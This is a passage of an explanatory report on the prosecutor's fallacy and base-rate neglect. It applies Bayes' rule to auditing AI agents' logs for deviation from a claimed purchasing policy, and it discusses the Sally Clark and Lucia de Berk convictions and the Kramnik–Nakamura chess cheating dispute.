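# The prosecutor's fallacy and base-rate neglect in accusing AI agents of deviating from their claimed policy

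## What a small probability under the claimed policy does and does not show

The prosecutor's fallacy is the mistake of treating the probability of the evidence if the accused were innocent as the probability that the accused is innocent given the evidence. William Thompson and Edward Schumann named it in 1987, with criminal trials in mind. Base-rate neglect is the related mistake of judging a case from its own evidence while ignoring how common the suspected thing is.

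Accusations against AI agents leave room for both the prosecutor's fallacy and base-rate neglect. An AI agent is a program, now usually built on a language model, that takes actions for somebody, such as ordering goods or editing code. The *operator* is the person or company that runs the agent and vouches for it. The *claimed policy* is the rule by which the operator says the agent chooses its actions. It is usually probabilistic. For example, a company might state that its purchasing agent picks a supplier affiliated with the company 15% of the time and an independent supplier otherwise. Such a rule allows any sequence of choices but makes some logs common and others rare, so when an outsider finds a log full of affiliated purchases, the operator can always answer that they happened by chance. An *adjudicator* (a person, a panel or another AI system) then decides whether to uphold the accusation.

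The accuser alleges *deviation*, meaning that the logged actions came from some policy other than the claimed one. A mistyped setting or a secret instruction can each produce a deviation, which is *deliberate* only if the operator or the agent intended it. Calculations from a log can at best establish deviation. Establishing intent requires other evidence, because a higher rate of affiliated purchases looks the same in the log whether a manager ordered it or a software update caused it.

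### Long logs are always improbable

A language model writes text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, drawing each from a probability distribution over all possible next tokens. The probability of a whole transcript is the product of the probabilities of the tokens drawn, so a long transcript usually has a tiny probability even under the policy that wrote it. *Entropy* measures how unpredictable each draw is, and one bit is the unpredictability of a fair coin toss. A transcript of 1,000 tokens that averages one bit per token has a probability of about 2 to the power −1000, or roughly 1 in 10 to the power 301.

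This holds for real models as well as for coins. Mudireddy, Bell and Mudumbai (2024), in *Slaves to the Law of Large Numbers*, proved that the average negative log-probability per token of a text generated by a model converges, as the text grows longer, to the average entropy of the distributions from which the model drew its tokens. When they had two open models, GPT-2 and Llama 3.1 8B, generate long texts and score their own output, the two quantities stayed within two standard deviations of each other throughout.

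One bit per token is also a realistic order of magnitude, though somewhat high for some models. *LLM Probability Concentration* (Yang, Li and Holtzman, 2025) reports entropy as a "branching factor", the effective number of plausible next tokens. One bit corresponds to a branching factor of 2. In its measurements, the training that turns a raw model into an assistant cuts the factor by two to five times overall, and at the start of an output from as much as 12 to as little as 1.2. Even if an assistant's branching factor stayed at 1.2 for 1,000 tokens, its transcript would have a probability of about 1 in 10⁷⁹. An accuser who cited that number would be citing something true of nearly every honest log of the same length.

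A high probability under the claimed policy also doesn't show that an agent followed it. Mudireddy and colleagues scored a passage of *Alice in Wonderland* that Llama had evidently memorised. The model gave each next token a probability of about 99%, and the passage was more probable, relative to its entropy, than the model's own writing. Yet the model would almost never produce the whole passage by ordinary sampling, because at 99% per token it would depart from the text after about a hundred tokens on average.

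The philosopher Elliott Sober argues in *Intelligent Design and Probability Reasoning* that *modus tollens* has no probabilistic version. If a hypothesis rules out an observation and the observation occurs, the hypothesis is false. But if the hypothesis only makes the observation extremely improbable, the observation can occur and leave the hypothesis as credible as before. Sober also argues that evidence is comparative, so an observation can favour a hypothesis only relative to another one. He was writing against the argument that living things are too improbable to have arisen without a designer, but the same objections apply to an accuser who shows only that an agent's logged actions were very improbable under its claimed policy.

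### What a p-value adds

The standard statistical solution to the problem of length is to reduce the log to a summary, such as the number of affiliated purchases, and calculate how often the claimed policy would give a summary at least as extreme as the one observed. This probability is the *p-value*. Unlike the probability of the exact log, it does not shrink just because the log is long. An agent that follows its claimed policy will get a p-value of 0.01 or less at most about 1% of the time.

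A small p-value is a sign that the log fits poorly with the claimed policy or with one of the assumptions behind the calculation. Independence is the assumption most likely to fail. If a purchasing agent tends to stay with whichever supplier it used last, twenty purchases reflect fewer than twenty independent choices, and a count that looks extreme may be ordinary.

The p-value does not give the probability that the operator's claim is true. *The ASA's Statement on p-Values* (Wasserstein and Lazar, 2016) describes it as "a statement about data in relation to a specified hypothetical explanation" and lists reading it as the probability that the explanation is true among the misuses of p-values. The warning has had limited effect. In *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues (2026) reviewed 55 studies with more than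 15,000 participants and repeatedly found people who read p-values as probabilities of hypotheses. The participants were students, clinicians, researchers and statisticians, so an adjudicator with some statistical training could make the same error.

### The odds form of Bayes' rule

To derive the probability of deviation from the log, let C stand for "the agent followed the claimed policy", D for "the agent followed the *alternative policy*", and L for the log. The alternative policy is the particular other policy that the accuser names. P(L | C) is the probability of the log given C, and P(C | L) is the probability of C given the log.

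The probability that D is true and the log also comes out as L can be built up in either order:

P(L | D) × P(D) = P(D | L) × P(L)

The same goes for the claimed policy:

P(L | C) × P(C) = P(C | L) × P(L)

Dividing the upper line by the lower one removes P(L), the overall probability of seeing such a log, which nobody would know how to calculate. What remains is the odds form of Bayes' rule:

P(D | L) / P(C | L) = [P(L | D) / P(L | C)] × [P(D) / P(C)]

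The last term is the *prior odds*, the odds of deviation before anyone considers the logged actions. The middle term is the *Bayes factor*, which forensic scientists call a likelihood ratio. It is how many times more probable the logged actions are under the alternative policy than under the claimed one. Multiplying the two terms gives the posterior odds. Odds of x to 1 equal a probability of x / (x + 1), so the posterior odds can be converted into the *posterior probability* of deviation, which is the figure the adjudicator wants.

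In *The Prosecutor's Fallacy and Expert Testimony*, Cuellar (2025) assigns the Bayes factor to the expert who examined the evidence, and the prior and posterior odds to whoever decides the case. That division suits a dispute over an agent fairly well. An analyst can calculate how probable a log is under two stated policies, but the *base rate*, meaning how often operators in some stated group deviate, has to come from outside the log.

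### Nine affiliated purchases in twenty

Suppose the purchasing agent with the 15% policy makes 20 purchases and picks the affiliated supplier in 9 of them. The expected number under the claimed policy is 3. If the purchases are independent, the probability of exactly 9 is about 0.0011, and the probability of 9 or more, which is the p-value, is about 0.0013. If ten thousand honest agents following this policy were audited in this way, about thirteen of them would pick the affiliated supplier 9 or more times.

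The accuser now has to name an alternative policy, such as that the agent secretly picks the affiliated supplier 40% of the time. Each affiliated purchase is then 0.40 / 0.15 = 2.67 times as probable under the alternative as under the claimed policy, and each independent purchase is 0.60 / 0.85 = 0.71 times as probable. Multiplying these ratios across the nine affiliated purchases (about 6,819) and the eleven independent ones (about 0.0217) gives a Bayes factor of about 148. The Bayes factor is the same whether the analyst uses the exact order of purchases or only the total, because the number of possible orders (167,960) is a factor in the total's probability under both policies and cancels. The exact order has a probability of only about 6 in a billion under the claimed policy, compared with 0.0011 for the total, but it is no stronger evidence against the agent.

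A Bayes factor of 148 is substantial evidence, but the probability that the accusation is true also depends on the prior. If 1 operator in 1,000 deviates in this way, the posterior probability of deviation is about 13%. If 1 in 100 does, it is about 60%, and if 1 in 5 does, about 97%.

A p-value of 0.0013 is compatible with only a 13% probability that the agent deviated. Suppose 100 of 100,000 operators run the secret 40% policy. About 16 of those 100 will have a log with exactly nine affiliated purchases. About 108 of the 99,900 honest operators, roughly one in a thousand, will too. If an adjudicator knows only that an operator's log is one of these 124, the probability that its agent deviated is 16/124, or about 13%.

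Although 13% is low, the log is still evidence of deviation, because it raised the probability from 0.1%. *The Measurement of Statistical Evidence as the Basis for Statistical Reasoning* (Evans, 2019) uses the prosecutor's fallacy to make the same distinction between having evidence for a claim and the claim being probable. Suppose one member of a population of size N has committed a crime, and m members share a trait found at the scene. A person with the trait has a 1/m probability of guilt, which may be small, but the trait is evidence of guilt because the probability was 1/N before anyone knew about it. In a town of 10,000 with ten carriers, the trait raises the probability from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 10. For the purchasing agent, a sensible response to 13% might be to collect another month of purchases, since the log has made deviation over a hundred times more probable.

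### The Bayes factor moves with the alternative policy

The 40% in the example was the accuser's choice. Other choices give other answers from the same 20 purchases:

| Affiliated rate under the alternative policy | Probability of exactly 9 in 20 | Bayes factor | Posterior, prior 1 in 1,000 | Posterior, prior 1 in 100 | Posterior, prior 1 in 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.0074 | 6.8 | 0.7% | 6% | 63% |
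| 40% | 0.16 | 148 | 13% | 60% | 97% |
| 60% | 0.071 | 66 | 6% | 40% | 94% |
| 90% | 0.00000065 | 0.0006 | 0.00006% | 0.0006% | 0.015% |

The p-value is 0.0013 in every row because it doesn't depend on the alternative. The Bayes factor falls from 148 to 0.0006, so at the bottom of the table it favours the claimed policy. An agent told to use the affiliated supplier 90% of the time would do so in about 18 purchases out of 20. Nine such purchases are unlikely under the claimed policy, where the expected number is 3, but far less likely under the 90% policy. If those two policies were the only candidates, the log would favour the claimed policy by more than 1,600 to 1. The log favours the claimed policy over any alternative with a rate above about 78%.

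An accuser therefore cannot attach a Bayes factor to the vague claim that "something is off." Setting the alternative at 45%, to match the observed 9 in 20, gives the highest Bayes factor that any fixed rate can reach with this log, about 164. An accuser who fits the alternative to the log in this way should present the result as an upper limit on the strength of the evidence.

The accuser often does not know the rate. One remedy is to spread the alternative over a range. Treating every rate from 0% to 100% as equally plausible lowers the Bayes factor to about 44, because many of those rates fit the log badly. Another remedy is to choose a narrower range and report the lowest Bayes factor in it. For any rate between 30% and 60%, the Bayes factor is at least 60, so the accuser can report that minimum without choosing a single rate. *A Fully Specified Bayes Factor Range for Hypothesis Testing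 and Sensitivity Analysis* (2026) applies a similar idea to process tracing, a method for testing a causal account of a single case against a rival account. Its "worst-case" Bayes factor uses the version of the rival account that best fits the evidence. When at least as many pieces of evidence support the main account as support the rival, the true Bayes factor cannot be lower, whichever version the rival's proponents prefer. Readers can therefore rely on this figure without first agreeing on how to formulate the rival account.

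The posterior probabilities in the table also depend on the assumption that each row's alternative policy is the only way to deviate. If half of all deviating operators used a 40% rate and the other half a 90% rate, the Bayes factor for deviation in general would be the average of the two, about 74, and a prior of 1 in 100 would give a posterior of 43% instead of 60%.

### Swapping the conditionals and ignoring the base rate

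An accuser who reads the p-value of 0.0013 as a 0.13% chance that the operator is telling the truth has swapped two conditional probabilities. The p-value is a probability of logs given the claimed policy, while the accuser is claiming a probability of the policy given the log. With a prior of 1 in 100 and the 40% alternative, the chance that the operator is telling the truth is about 40%, which is about 300 times the accuser's figure.

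A reader can avoid confusing a conditional probability with its reverse and still go wrong by ignoring base rates. *DIAG* (2026), a paper on training language models to do mathematics, gives an example. Machine A makes 60% of a factory's items, and 5% of its output is defective. Machine B makes the other 40%, with 3% defective. Asked for the probability that a defective item came from A, the model in training answered 5 / (5 + 3), or 62.5%. It was right to compare the defect rates, but it left out how much each machine produces. The correct answer is 5/7, about 71%, which is close enough to 62.5% that the error is easy to miss. In a follow-up question, A makes only 1% of the items, and the same method still gives 62.5%, while the correct answer is 1.66%. The model had checked its work by confirming that 5/8 and 3/8 add up to one, but this check could not catch the error because any two shares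 that make up a whole add up to one.

Writers do not always distinguish the prosecutor's fallacy from base-rate neglect. *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (2025), for instance, uses "prosecutor's fallacy" for the belief that a large likelihood ratio by itself makes a flagged person a likely target, which this report calls base-rate neglect. The distinction matters because someone who has swapped the conditionals needs to reword the claim, while someone who has ignored the base rate has worded it correctly and needs to find the base rate.

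That number matters most when an operator or a platform screens many agents with a fixed rule, such as "flag any agent with nine or more affiliated purchases in twenty". The rule's *false-alarm rate*, the share of honest agents that it flags, is 0.13%. Its *detection rate*, the share of deviating agents that it flags, is about 40% for agents that follow the 40% policy. The surveillance paper shows that when the base rate is far below the false-alarm rate, most flagged agents are innocent, even if the false-alarm rate is small. If 1 agent in 10,000 deviates, about 97% of the agents flagged by this rule are honest.

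Making a test stricter does not remove the need to know the base rate. *Fighting Fire with Fire* (2026), which deals with detecting students who copy answers from AI assistants, explains that the prior affects how likely a flagged student is to have copied, but not the test's threshold or error rates. Its experiments report results for assumed priors of 1% and 5%. *Policy-Conditioned AI-Use Detection* (2026) applies this reasoning to academic publishing, where the question is whether an author broke a rule on using AI. A detector's score can't be interpreted without an assumption about how common violations are, so the paper proposes replacing the verdict "AI detected" with, for example, an estimated probability of 0.38 that prohibited drafting took place, along with a warning about where the estimate is weak.

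A screening rule's error rates can mislead when applied to an individual case. Dividing the detection rate by the false-alarm rate gives about 304, which is the correct Bayes factor for an adjudicator who knows only that the agent made at least nine affiliated purchases. If the adjudicator knows that the count was exactly nine, the correct factor is 148. Nine is the lowest count that triggers the flag, and the 304 also reflects higher counts, such as twelve or fifteen, which are stronger evidence of deviation.

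### An even prior that nobody chose

Suppose an adjudicator is given a Bayes factor of 148 and concludes that the odds of deviation are 148 to 1. This is base-rate neglect. By Bayes' rule, the posterior odds are the Bayes factor times the prior odds, so they equal the Bayes factor only if the prior odds are 1. The adjudicator has implicitly assumed that half of all operators in this position deviate, which gives a posterior probability of 99.3%.

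Cuellar defines the prosecutor's fallacy for likelihood ratios in this way, and illustrates it with a murder case whose details she altered for privacy. Police found a zipper pull tab in the defendant's backyard that was consistent with the victim's jacket. A clothing store had ordered 5 million such zippers for the state in the year before the murder, and Cuellar guesses that there were a hundred times as many pull tabs of other kinds. The likelihood ratio is 101. On the same figures, the prior odds that this tab came from the victim's jacket are 1 in 505 million, so the posterior odds are about 1 in 5 million. The example is extreme, and its prior is open to dispute because it treats a tab from a suspect's backyard as a random pick from all the pull tabs in the state. A better prior would be higher, though hardly as high as one half.

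Paternity testing made a prior of 50% routine. In *State v. Spann*, a prosecution summarised by Quimbee that reached the New Jersey Supreme Court in 1993, an expert told the jury that the probability that the defendant was the father was 96.55%. The expert had combined the blood tests with an assumed prior of 50%, so the blood tests alone carried a Bayes factor of about 28. A juror who put the probability of paternity at 1 in 10 based on the other evidence should have ended at about 76%. In another paternity case, whose opinion FindLaw reproduces, the laboratory also assigned a prior of 0.5, although it knew nothing about the non-genetic evidence that this number was supposed to represent. The law article *Probabilities and Proof* compares courts that accept such percentages to Rabelais's Judge Bridlegoose, who decided cases by throwing dice, because both treat the evidence in every case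 as evenly balanced.

Some statisticians would rather not use a prior at all. In *Popper's falsification and corroboration from the statistical perspectives*, Lee and Pawitan (2020) consider a prosecutor whose evidence has a probability of 1 in 100 million if the defendant is innocent and 1 if the defendant is guilty. They maintain that the prosecutor commits no fallacy by arguing from the ratio of those two numbers, but does commit one by calling 1 in 100 million the probability of innocence. They doubt that opposing parties could ever agree on a prior, and they ask how a prior probability of guilt would be compatible with the presumption of innocence.

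They are right that the accuser can present a Bayes factor and stop there, but the adjudicator has to go further, because upholding the accusation expresses some confidence that it is true, and a ratio of 148 is compatible with a probability of 13% or 97%, depending on the prior. Without settling on a prior, the adjudicator can calculate how high it would have to be. For a ratio of 100 million, a posterior of 95% requires only that about 1 defendant in 5 million be guilty before the evidence comes in, which in most cases nobody would dispute. For the purchasing agent, a posterior of 95% requires a prior of about 11%, so the adjudicator would have to believe, before opening the log, that about one such operator in nine was running the 40% policy.

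## Two murder trials built on a small probability: Sally Clark and Lucia de Berk

A parent or nurse accused over deaths that may have been natural can answer that they happened by chance, as an operator can about an improbable log. Courts convicted Sally Clark, an English mother, and Lucia de Berk, a Dutch nurse, after hearing that the innocent explanation had a tiny probability. Both convictions were later overturned.

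### How 1 in 8,543 became 1 in 73 million

In November 1999 a jury at Chester Crown Court convicted Sally Clark, a solicitor, of murdering her sons Christopher, who died at 11 weeks, and Harry, who died a year later at 8 weeks. Nobody had seen her harm either child. The case against her consisted mainly of disputed medical evidence, but the jury also heard a statistic from the paediatrician Roy Meadow.

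Meadow took the figure from a study of sudden infant death syndrome (SIDS, or cot death) that covered about 470,000 births. SIDS is the label for an infant death that remains unexplained after a full investigation. The overall rate was 1 in 1,303, but it was 1 in 8,543 in families with no smoker, at least one wage earner and no young mother with an earlier child. The Clarks were such a family, so Meadow multiplied 8,543 by itself and told the jury that the chance of two cot deaths was about 1 in 73 million. Scheurer's *Convicted on Statistics?* quotes his testimony that this would happen by chance once every hundred years. He compared it to backing an 80-to-1 outsider in the Grand National, an annual horse race, and winning four years running.

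Squaring is valid only if a first cot death in a family leaves the chance of a second unchanged. The Royal Statistical Society's *Letter from the President to the Lord Chancellor* (2002) objected that unknown genetic or environmental factors may predispose some families to cot death. The statistician Philip Dawid explained in a report for Clark's appeal, *Statement of Professor A. P. Dawid*, that a first cot death makes it more likely that the family has such a factor, and therefore that the next baby will die too. Dawid also thought the 1 in 8,543 was imprecise. A rate three times as high would fit the study about as well, and its square would be roughly 1 in 9 million.

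The "once every hundred years" was also flawed because Meadow had applied a figure for low-risk families to all of the roughly 700,000 births a year in the UK. Squaring the overall cot death rate instead gives 1 in 1.7 million, or about one double cot death every two and a half years, even if the deaths are independent.

In *Sudden Infant Death or Murder?* (2007), the philosopher Neven Sesardic defends Meadow's assumption that the two deaths were independent. He quotes several SIDS researchers who found little or no extra risk to later siblings, and points out that bereaved parents take more care with the next child. Even if the risk to the second child were four times higher, the probability of two cot deaths in a family like the Clarks would be about 1 in 18 million. If Sesardic is right, the squaring was a fairly small error, and the larger one was to treat the result as the chance that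 Clark was innocent.

Her first appeal failed in 2000. The judges accepted that there had been mistakes in the statistics but called the other evidence "overwhelming". Her supporters then learned that the pathologist had never disclosed laboratory tests on Harry's blood and spinal fluid, which suggested that Harry might have died of an infection. In *Clark, R v* (2003), the Court of Appeal quashed both convictions mainly for that reason. The judges added that the jury should never have heard the 1 in 73 million figure in the way it did, because it amounted to telling jurors they could be "just about sure that this was a case of murder" without considering anything else. If the lawyers had argued the point fully, the statistics would probably have been enough to win the appeal.

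### Two natural deaths against two murders

The Royal Statistical Society wrote that a jury has to weigh two explanations, and that two murders may be even less likely than two cot deaths. Dawid squared the rate of infant murder, as Meadow had squared the rate of cot death. Of 649,489 babies born in England and Wales in 1996, 14 were officially classified as murdered in their first year. Squaring that rate gives 1 in 2.15 billion, so one could rule out murder by the reasoning used at the trial. By these calculations, which are equally crude, two cot deaths are about 29 times as probable as two murders.

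In the odds form of Bayes' rule, the 73 million is a Bayes factor, because the deaths are certain if the mother killed both babies. The jury never heard the prior, which is 1 in 2.15 billion.

Ray Hill, a mathematician at Salford University, tried to compare the probabilities of two cot deaths and two homicides in one family using realistic figures. About 30 of the 650,000 babies born each year in England and Wales were homicide victims, or 1 in 21,700, and a single cot death was about 17 times as common as a single infant homicide. Both kinds of death become more probable once one has occurred in the family. Allowing for this, Hill estimated in *Multiple sudden infant deaths* that the probability of guilt from the two deaths alone was as low as 10%, or odds of about 9 to 1 in favour of natural causes. The fall from 17 to 9 implies that a second homicide after a first is about twice as likely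 as a second cot death after a first.

A direct count gave the same result. Robert Carpenter and colleagues followed 6,373 infants in a British programme for families who had already lost a baby. Newswise's *Repeated unexpected infant deaths most likely to be from natural causes* reports that they found 18 families with two SIDS deaths and two families with probable double homicides. The 9 to 1 ratio is very uncertain because it depends on only two homicide cases. Sesardic also argues that the study counted some suspicious deaths as SIDS.

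Recorded cot deaths are so much more common than recorded homicides that misclassifying even a small share of them changes the ratio greatly. Sesardic calculates that if 10% of recorded cot deaths were really hidden killings, the ratio of cot deaths to homicides for single deaths would fall from about 16 to 5.6. With his highest estimate for the risk of a repeat cot death, four times the ordinary risk, double murder would then be the more probable explanation if more than about 1.5% of parents who had secretly killed one baby went on to kill the next. Nobody can measure that percentage, because the first killings are by definition undiscovered. The ratio is therefore uncertain, and it may not even be clear which explanation it favours, but none of these estimates comes anywhere near 73 million to 1 against the mother.

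The medical evidence then has to be added. In an illustration with invented numbers, Dawid starts with odds of 3 to 1 in favour of SIDS and supposes that the medical findings are five times as probable if the babies were murdered as if they died of SIDS. The odds become 5 to 3 in favour of murder, a probability of 62.5%. (In *R v Adams*, the Court of Appeal had discouraged asking jurors to do such sums.) The comparison also has to include every serious explanation. The evidence that freed Clark pointed to an infection, which is neither SIDS nor murder.

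The same comparison applies to an agent's log. Suppose an agent has twice sent a customer's refund to the same wrong account, and that an agent following its claimed policy would do this by accident once in a million cases. Suppose also that only 1 operator in 5 million sets up an agent to steal refunds in this way. Among 10 million agents, about ten would have such a log by accident and two by design, so the probability of theft is only 2 in 12, or 17%, even though such accidents are rare. Finding out who owns the account would help far more in determining whether this was theft than a more precise estimate of the accident rate.

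### Lucia de Berk and the shift records

Lucia de Berk was a nurse at the Juliana Children's Hospital in The Hague. In 2001, after a child in her care died suddenly, the hospital went back over earlier deaths and resuscitations on her shifts. Investigators extended the search to two wards of the Red Cross Hospital, where she had also worked, and counted "incidents" on all three wards:

| | Juliana ward | Red Cross ward 41 | Red Cross ward 42 |
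|---|---|---|---|
| All shifts | 1,029 | 366 | 339 |
| De Berk's shifts | 142 | 1 | 58 |
| All incidents | 8 | 5 | 14 |
| Incidents on her shifts | 8 | 1 | 5 |

Henk Elffers, a law psychologist who acted as statistician in the case, assumed that incidents fell on shifts at random. For each ward he calculated the probability that a nurse with de Berk's number of shifts would be present at at least as many incidents as she was. For the Juliana ward this was about 1 in 9 million. Because those incidents had drawn attention to her, he multiplied the probability by 27, the number of nurses on the ward, which gave about 1 in 335,000. The probabilities for the other two wards were about 1 in 73 and 1 in 14. He multiplied the three results and got 1 in 342 million.

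The court sentenced de Berk to life imprisonment in March 2003. Its judgment cited the 1 in 342 million as the probability that a nurse would "coincidentally" experience so many incidents. In *On the (ab)use of statistics in the legal case against the nurse*, Meester, Collins and colleagues (2008) find it unclear whether this wording commits the prosecutor's fallacy. They add that while two of them were testifying for the defence, the appeal judges certainly committed it.

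In 2004 the appeal court convicted de Berk of seven murders and three attempted murders, and left the statistics out of its judgment. *Elementary Statistics on Trial (the case of Lucia de Berk)* (Gill, Groeneboom and de Jong, 2010) argues that the statistics still influenced the verdict. The prosecution had to prove only one or two murders convincingly, and the court inferred the rest from how improbable it seemed that so many incidents would occur on one nurse's shifts. After a long campaign and a new review of the medical evidence, the courts released de Berk in 2008 and acquitted her in 2010.

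### Why the recalculations differed so much

Statisticians who reworked the shift data got very different answers:

| Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|
| Elffers: p-values of three wards multiplied | 1 in 342 million |
| Gill and colleagues: wards pooled, all nurses alike | 1 in 3.8 million |
| Meester and colleagues: Red Cross wards only, pooled | 1 in 263 |
| Meester and colleagues: Red Cross wards only, kept separate | 1 in 45 |
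| Gill and colleagues: wards pooled, nurses' incident rates vary | 1 in 49 |

Part of the gap comes from multiplying p-values, which is wrong even when the wards are independent. Meester and colleagues imagine a nurse who works on 100 wards and has an ordinary record on each, with a p-value of about one half. The product is 1 in 2 to the power 100, so she would look guiltier with every ward she worked on. R. A. Fisher's standard method corrects for this by calculating how often the product of three p-values would be that small by chance. For Elffers's three, it gives about 1 in 1.6 million. An analyst who tests an agent's log week by week and multiplies the p-values would make the same error, since ten ordinary weeks with a p-value of one half each give a product of 1 in 1,024.

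Meester and colleagues also left out the Juliana ward, because its incidents had made de Berk a suspect and so could not fairly be used to test the suspicion. Elffers had tried to correct for this by multiplying by 27, but they regard that factor as arbitrary, since he could equally have used the number of nurses in the whole hospital or in the Netherlands.

The 1 in 49 figure covers all three wards and is calculated without assuming that every nurse has the same chance of meeting an incident. At the average rate, a nurse who worked 201 shifts, as de Berk did, would expect 3.13 incidents, and de Berk had 14. Gill and colleagues let the rate vary from nurse to nurse according to an exponential distribution with the same average. The probability of 14 or more is then (3.13 / 4.13)¹⁴, or 0.0206. The rate can vary for innocent reasons. For example, nurses decide when to call a doctor, and that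 call starts an incident. *Healthcare serial killer or coincidence?* (Green, Gill and colleagues, 2022), a report for the Royal Statistical Society's forensic section, gives another example, a hospital where most deaths occurred in the morning, when most of the fully qualified nurses were at work.

Gill and colleagues call the variation in their model "modest", but it is large enough that if you pick two nurses at random, one will have at least twice the other's rate two-thirds of the time. Nobody had measured how much nurses really differ, so the 1 in 49 isn't the correct figure either. But the model shows that an unchecked assumption can change the answer by a factor of almost 80,000.

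The incident counts were unreliable. *Data selection and confounding in the court case of Lucia de Berk* (2007) describes how investigators counted incidents on de Berk's shifts but discarded others from her colleagues' shifts. According to *Statistical issues in Serial Killer Nurse cases* (2021), some medical experts classed incidents as suspicious because she had been there. If the Juliana staff had overlooked just six incidents in the 887 shifts without her, the probability for that ward would rise from 1 in 9 million to 1 in 6,329. A reviewer who already knows which agent is accused can distort a count in the same way when labeling its purchases "suspicious".

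The econometrician Aart de Vos tried a full Bayesian calculation, which Meester and colleagues summarise. He started from prior odds of 1 in 100,000 that a nurse is a murderer and gave the incidents a Bayes factor of 7,000. Together these put the probability of guilt below 7%. He then added factors of 50 for toxic substances in two patients' blood, 5 for a diary entry about a "compulsion" and one half for the absence of a confession, and ended at about 90%. Meester and colleagues object that he had no basis for these numbers. Without the toxicology, which Green and colleagues consider weak evidence, the probability drops to about 15%.

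### Five actions with one cause

Long before these two trials, in *People v. Collins* (1968), California's Supreme Court overturned a conviction that rested partly on multiplying the frequencies of traits without proof that they were independent. Assuming independence is often a worse mistake with software, because many actions depend on the same inputs.

Suppose an accuser finds five odd purchases in one day's log, each of which the claimed policy would produce 1 time in 100. Multiplied together, they have a probability of 1 in 10 billion. But the agent gets all its prices from a single feed, and on 1 day in 500 the feed is corrupted in a way that makes all five purchases certain. The agent is still following its claimed policy on those days, only with false prices. The probability of all five purchases under the claimed policy is therefore

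(1/500) × 1 + (499/500) × (1/100)⁵ ≈ 0.002,

or about 1 in 500. This is 20 million times the accuser's figure.

Checking the purchases one at a time would hardly reveal the mistake, because including the faulty feed raises the probability of each one only from 1% to 1.2%. But one odd purchase may mean that the feed is corrupted, so the probability of a second is then about 18%, and after two the probability of a third is about 95%. Dawid described the same pattern for cot deaths.

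If the alternative policy would make all five purchases certain, the Bayes factor falls from 10 billion to 500. With a prior probability of deviation of 1 in 1,000, the accuser's figure gives about a 1 in 10 million chance that the agent followed its policy. The corrected figure gives a 67% chance.

The 1 in 500 figure is invented, but a much rarer shared cause would still matter. A fault that occurs on one day in a million would be 10,000 times as probable as the accuser's coincidence. Anyone who reports 1 in 10 billion is in effect claiming that no shared innocent cause is more probable than that, and it is hard to see how anyone could know this about software.

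Investigators can look for such a cause, though. Green and colleagues describe an English neonatal ward where a rise in deaths had aroused suspicion. A statistician worked out the date the rise began, and a neonatologist recognised it as the day the ward had changed its milk formula supplier. In the purchasing agent's case, investigators could similarly check whether other agents on the same price feed made the same odd purchases that day.

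## Improbable play at chess and bridge: Nakamura, and Fantoni and Nunes

Nobody had measured how often a nurse like de Berk should encounter an incident, but a chess player's rating predicts results much as a claimed policy predicts an agent's actions. In the Elo rating system, a player rated d points above an opponent should score 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)) points per game on average, with 1 point for a win and half a point for a draw. Anyone who knows the ratings can work out how improbable a winning streak was for an honest player, and can then mistake that figure for the probability that the player was honest.

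### A streak with a probability of 1 in 35

In November 2023 Vladimir Kramnik, world chess champion from 2000 to 2007, suggested that Hikaru Nakamura, a five-time US champion, might have cheated on Chess.com. Nakamura had scored 45.5 points out of 46 in games with three minutes per player, and Kramnik argued that such a streak was too improbable.

Maharaj, Polson and Sokolov (2024), in *Kramnik vs Nakamura*, called this the prosecutor's fallacy and supplied the missing calculation. Nakamura's rating was about 3300, and his opponents averaged 2933. The Elo formula turns that gap into 0.8916, which they took as his chance of winning each game. The probability of exactly 45 wins in 46 games is then

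46 × 0.8916⁴⁵ × 0.1084 ≈ 0.0286,

or 1 in 35. Their prior came from Viswanathan Anand, another former world champion, who had said of online cheating that "it must be 1 in 10,000". Multiplying prior odds of 10,000 to 1 in favour of innocence by 0.0286 gives 286 to 1, a 99.65% probability that Nakamura was innocent. With a prior of about 1 in 500, the probability falls to 93.5%.

Maharaj and colleagues set the probability of the streak under cheating to one, which gives Kramnik's accusation the largest Bayes factor the streak allows. The actual probability is lower, because even a player with a computer's help might lose a game on time or lose a few on purpose. Whatever alternative policy the accuser names, the Bayes factor cannot exceed 1/0.0286, or about 35.

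The other inputs are weaker. Anand gave a personal impression, and it isn't clear whether he meant 1 in 10,000 players or games. The 0.0286 is too high because the Elo formula predicts the average score, which includes half a point for each draw, so the chance of a win is lower than 0.8916. The calculation also treats 45 wins and a loss as the same result as 45 wins and a draw.

Jeffrey Rosenthal, a statistician at the University of Toronto, had better data, because Chess.com gave him the results of all Nakamura's games on the site. Rosenthal (2025), in *An Investigation Into Probabilities of Streaks in Online Chess*, modelled wins and draws separately and used the two players' ratings in each game. He put the streak at 1 in 521 with a model fitted to games at all speeds, and at 1 in 231 with one fitted only to three-minute games. Putting his figures into the calculation by Maharaj and colleagues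 changes the result considerably:

| Probability of the streak if honest | Largest Bayes factor for cheating | Probability of innocence, prior 1 in 10,000 | Probability of innocence, prior 1 in 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 35 (Maharaj and colleagues) | 35 | 99.65% | 93.5% |
| 1 in 231 (Rosenthal, three-minute games) | 231 | 97.7% | 68% |
| 1 in 521 (Rosenthal, all games) | 521 | 95% | 49% |

The higher prior and the lowest streak probability give about even odds that Nakamura cheated. But every row is calculated as if someone had chosen the 46 games before he played them.

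### Forty-six games out of thousands

Nakamura objected that Kramnik had cherry-picked 46 games from more than 3,500. Maharaj and colleagues reply that this objection violates the likelihood principle, which holds that all the evidence in a set of data lies in its likelihood function, the probability of the data under each hypothesis. On this view, the reason somebody stopped collecting data doesn't matter.

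The principle is sound, but it applies to all the data, which here are the 3,500 games. They contain 76 non-overlapping runs of 46 games. If the opponents were similar throughout, an honest player has a 0.0286 chance of a 45-win streak in each run, and the chance of at least one such streak across the 76 runs is 1 − (1 − 0.0286)⁷⁶, or about 89%. *A Simple Way to Deal with Cherry-picking* (2018) proves the same formula for a biased reporter who searches a set of items for one with a small p-value.

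The 89% is a minimum, because a streak can also straddle two runs. In Rosenthal's example of 10,000 tosses of a fair coin, counting only non-overlapping runs gives an 18.4% chance of twelve heads in a row, but such a streak occurred in 69.8% of his simulations.

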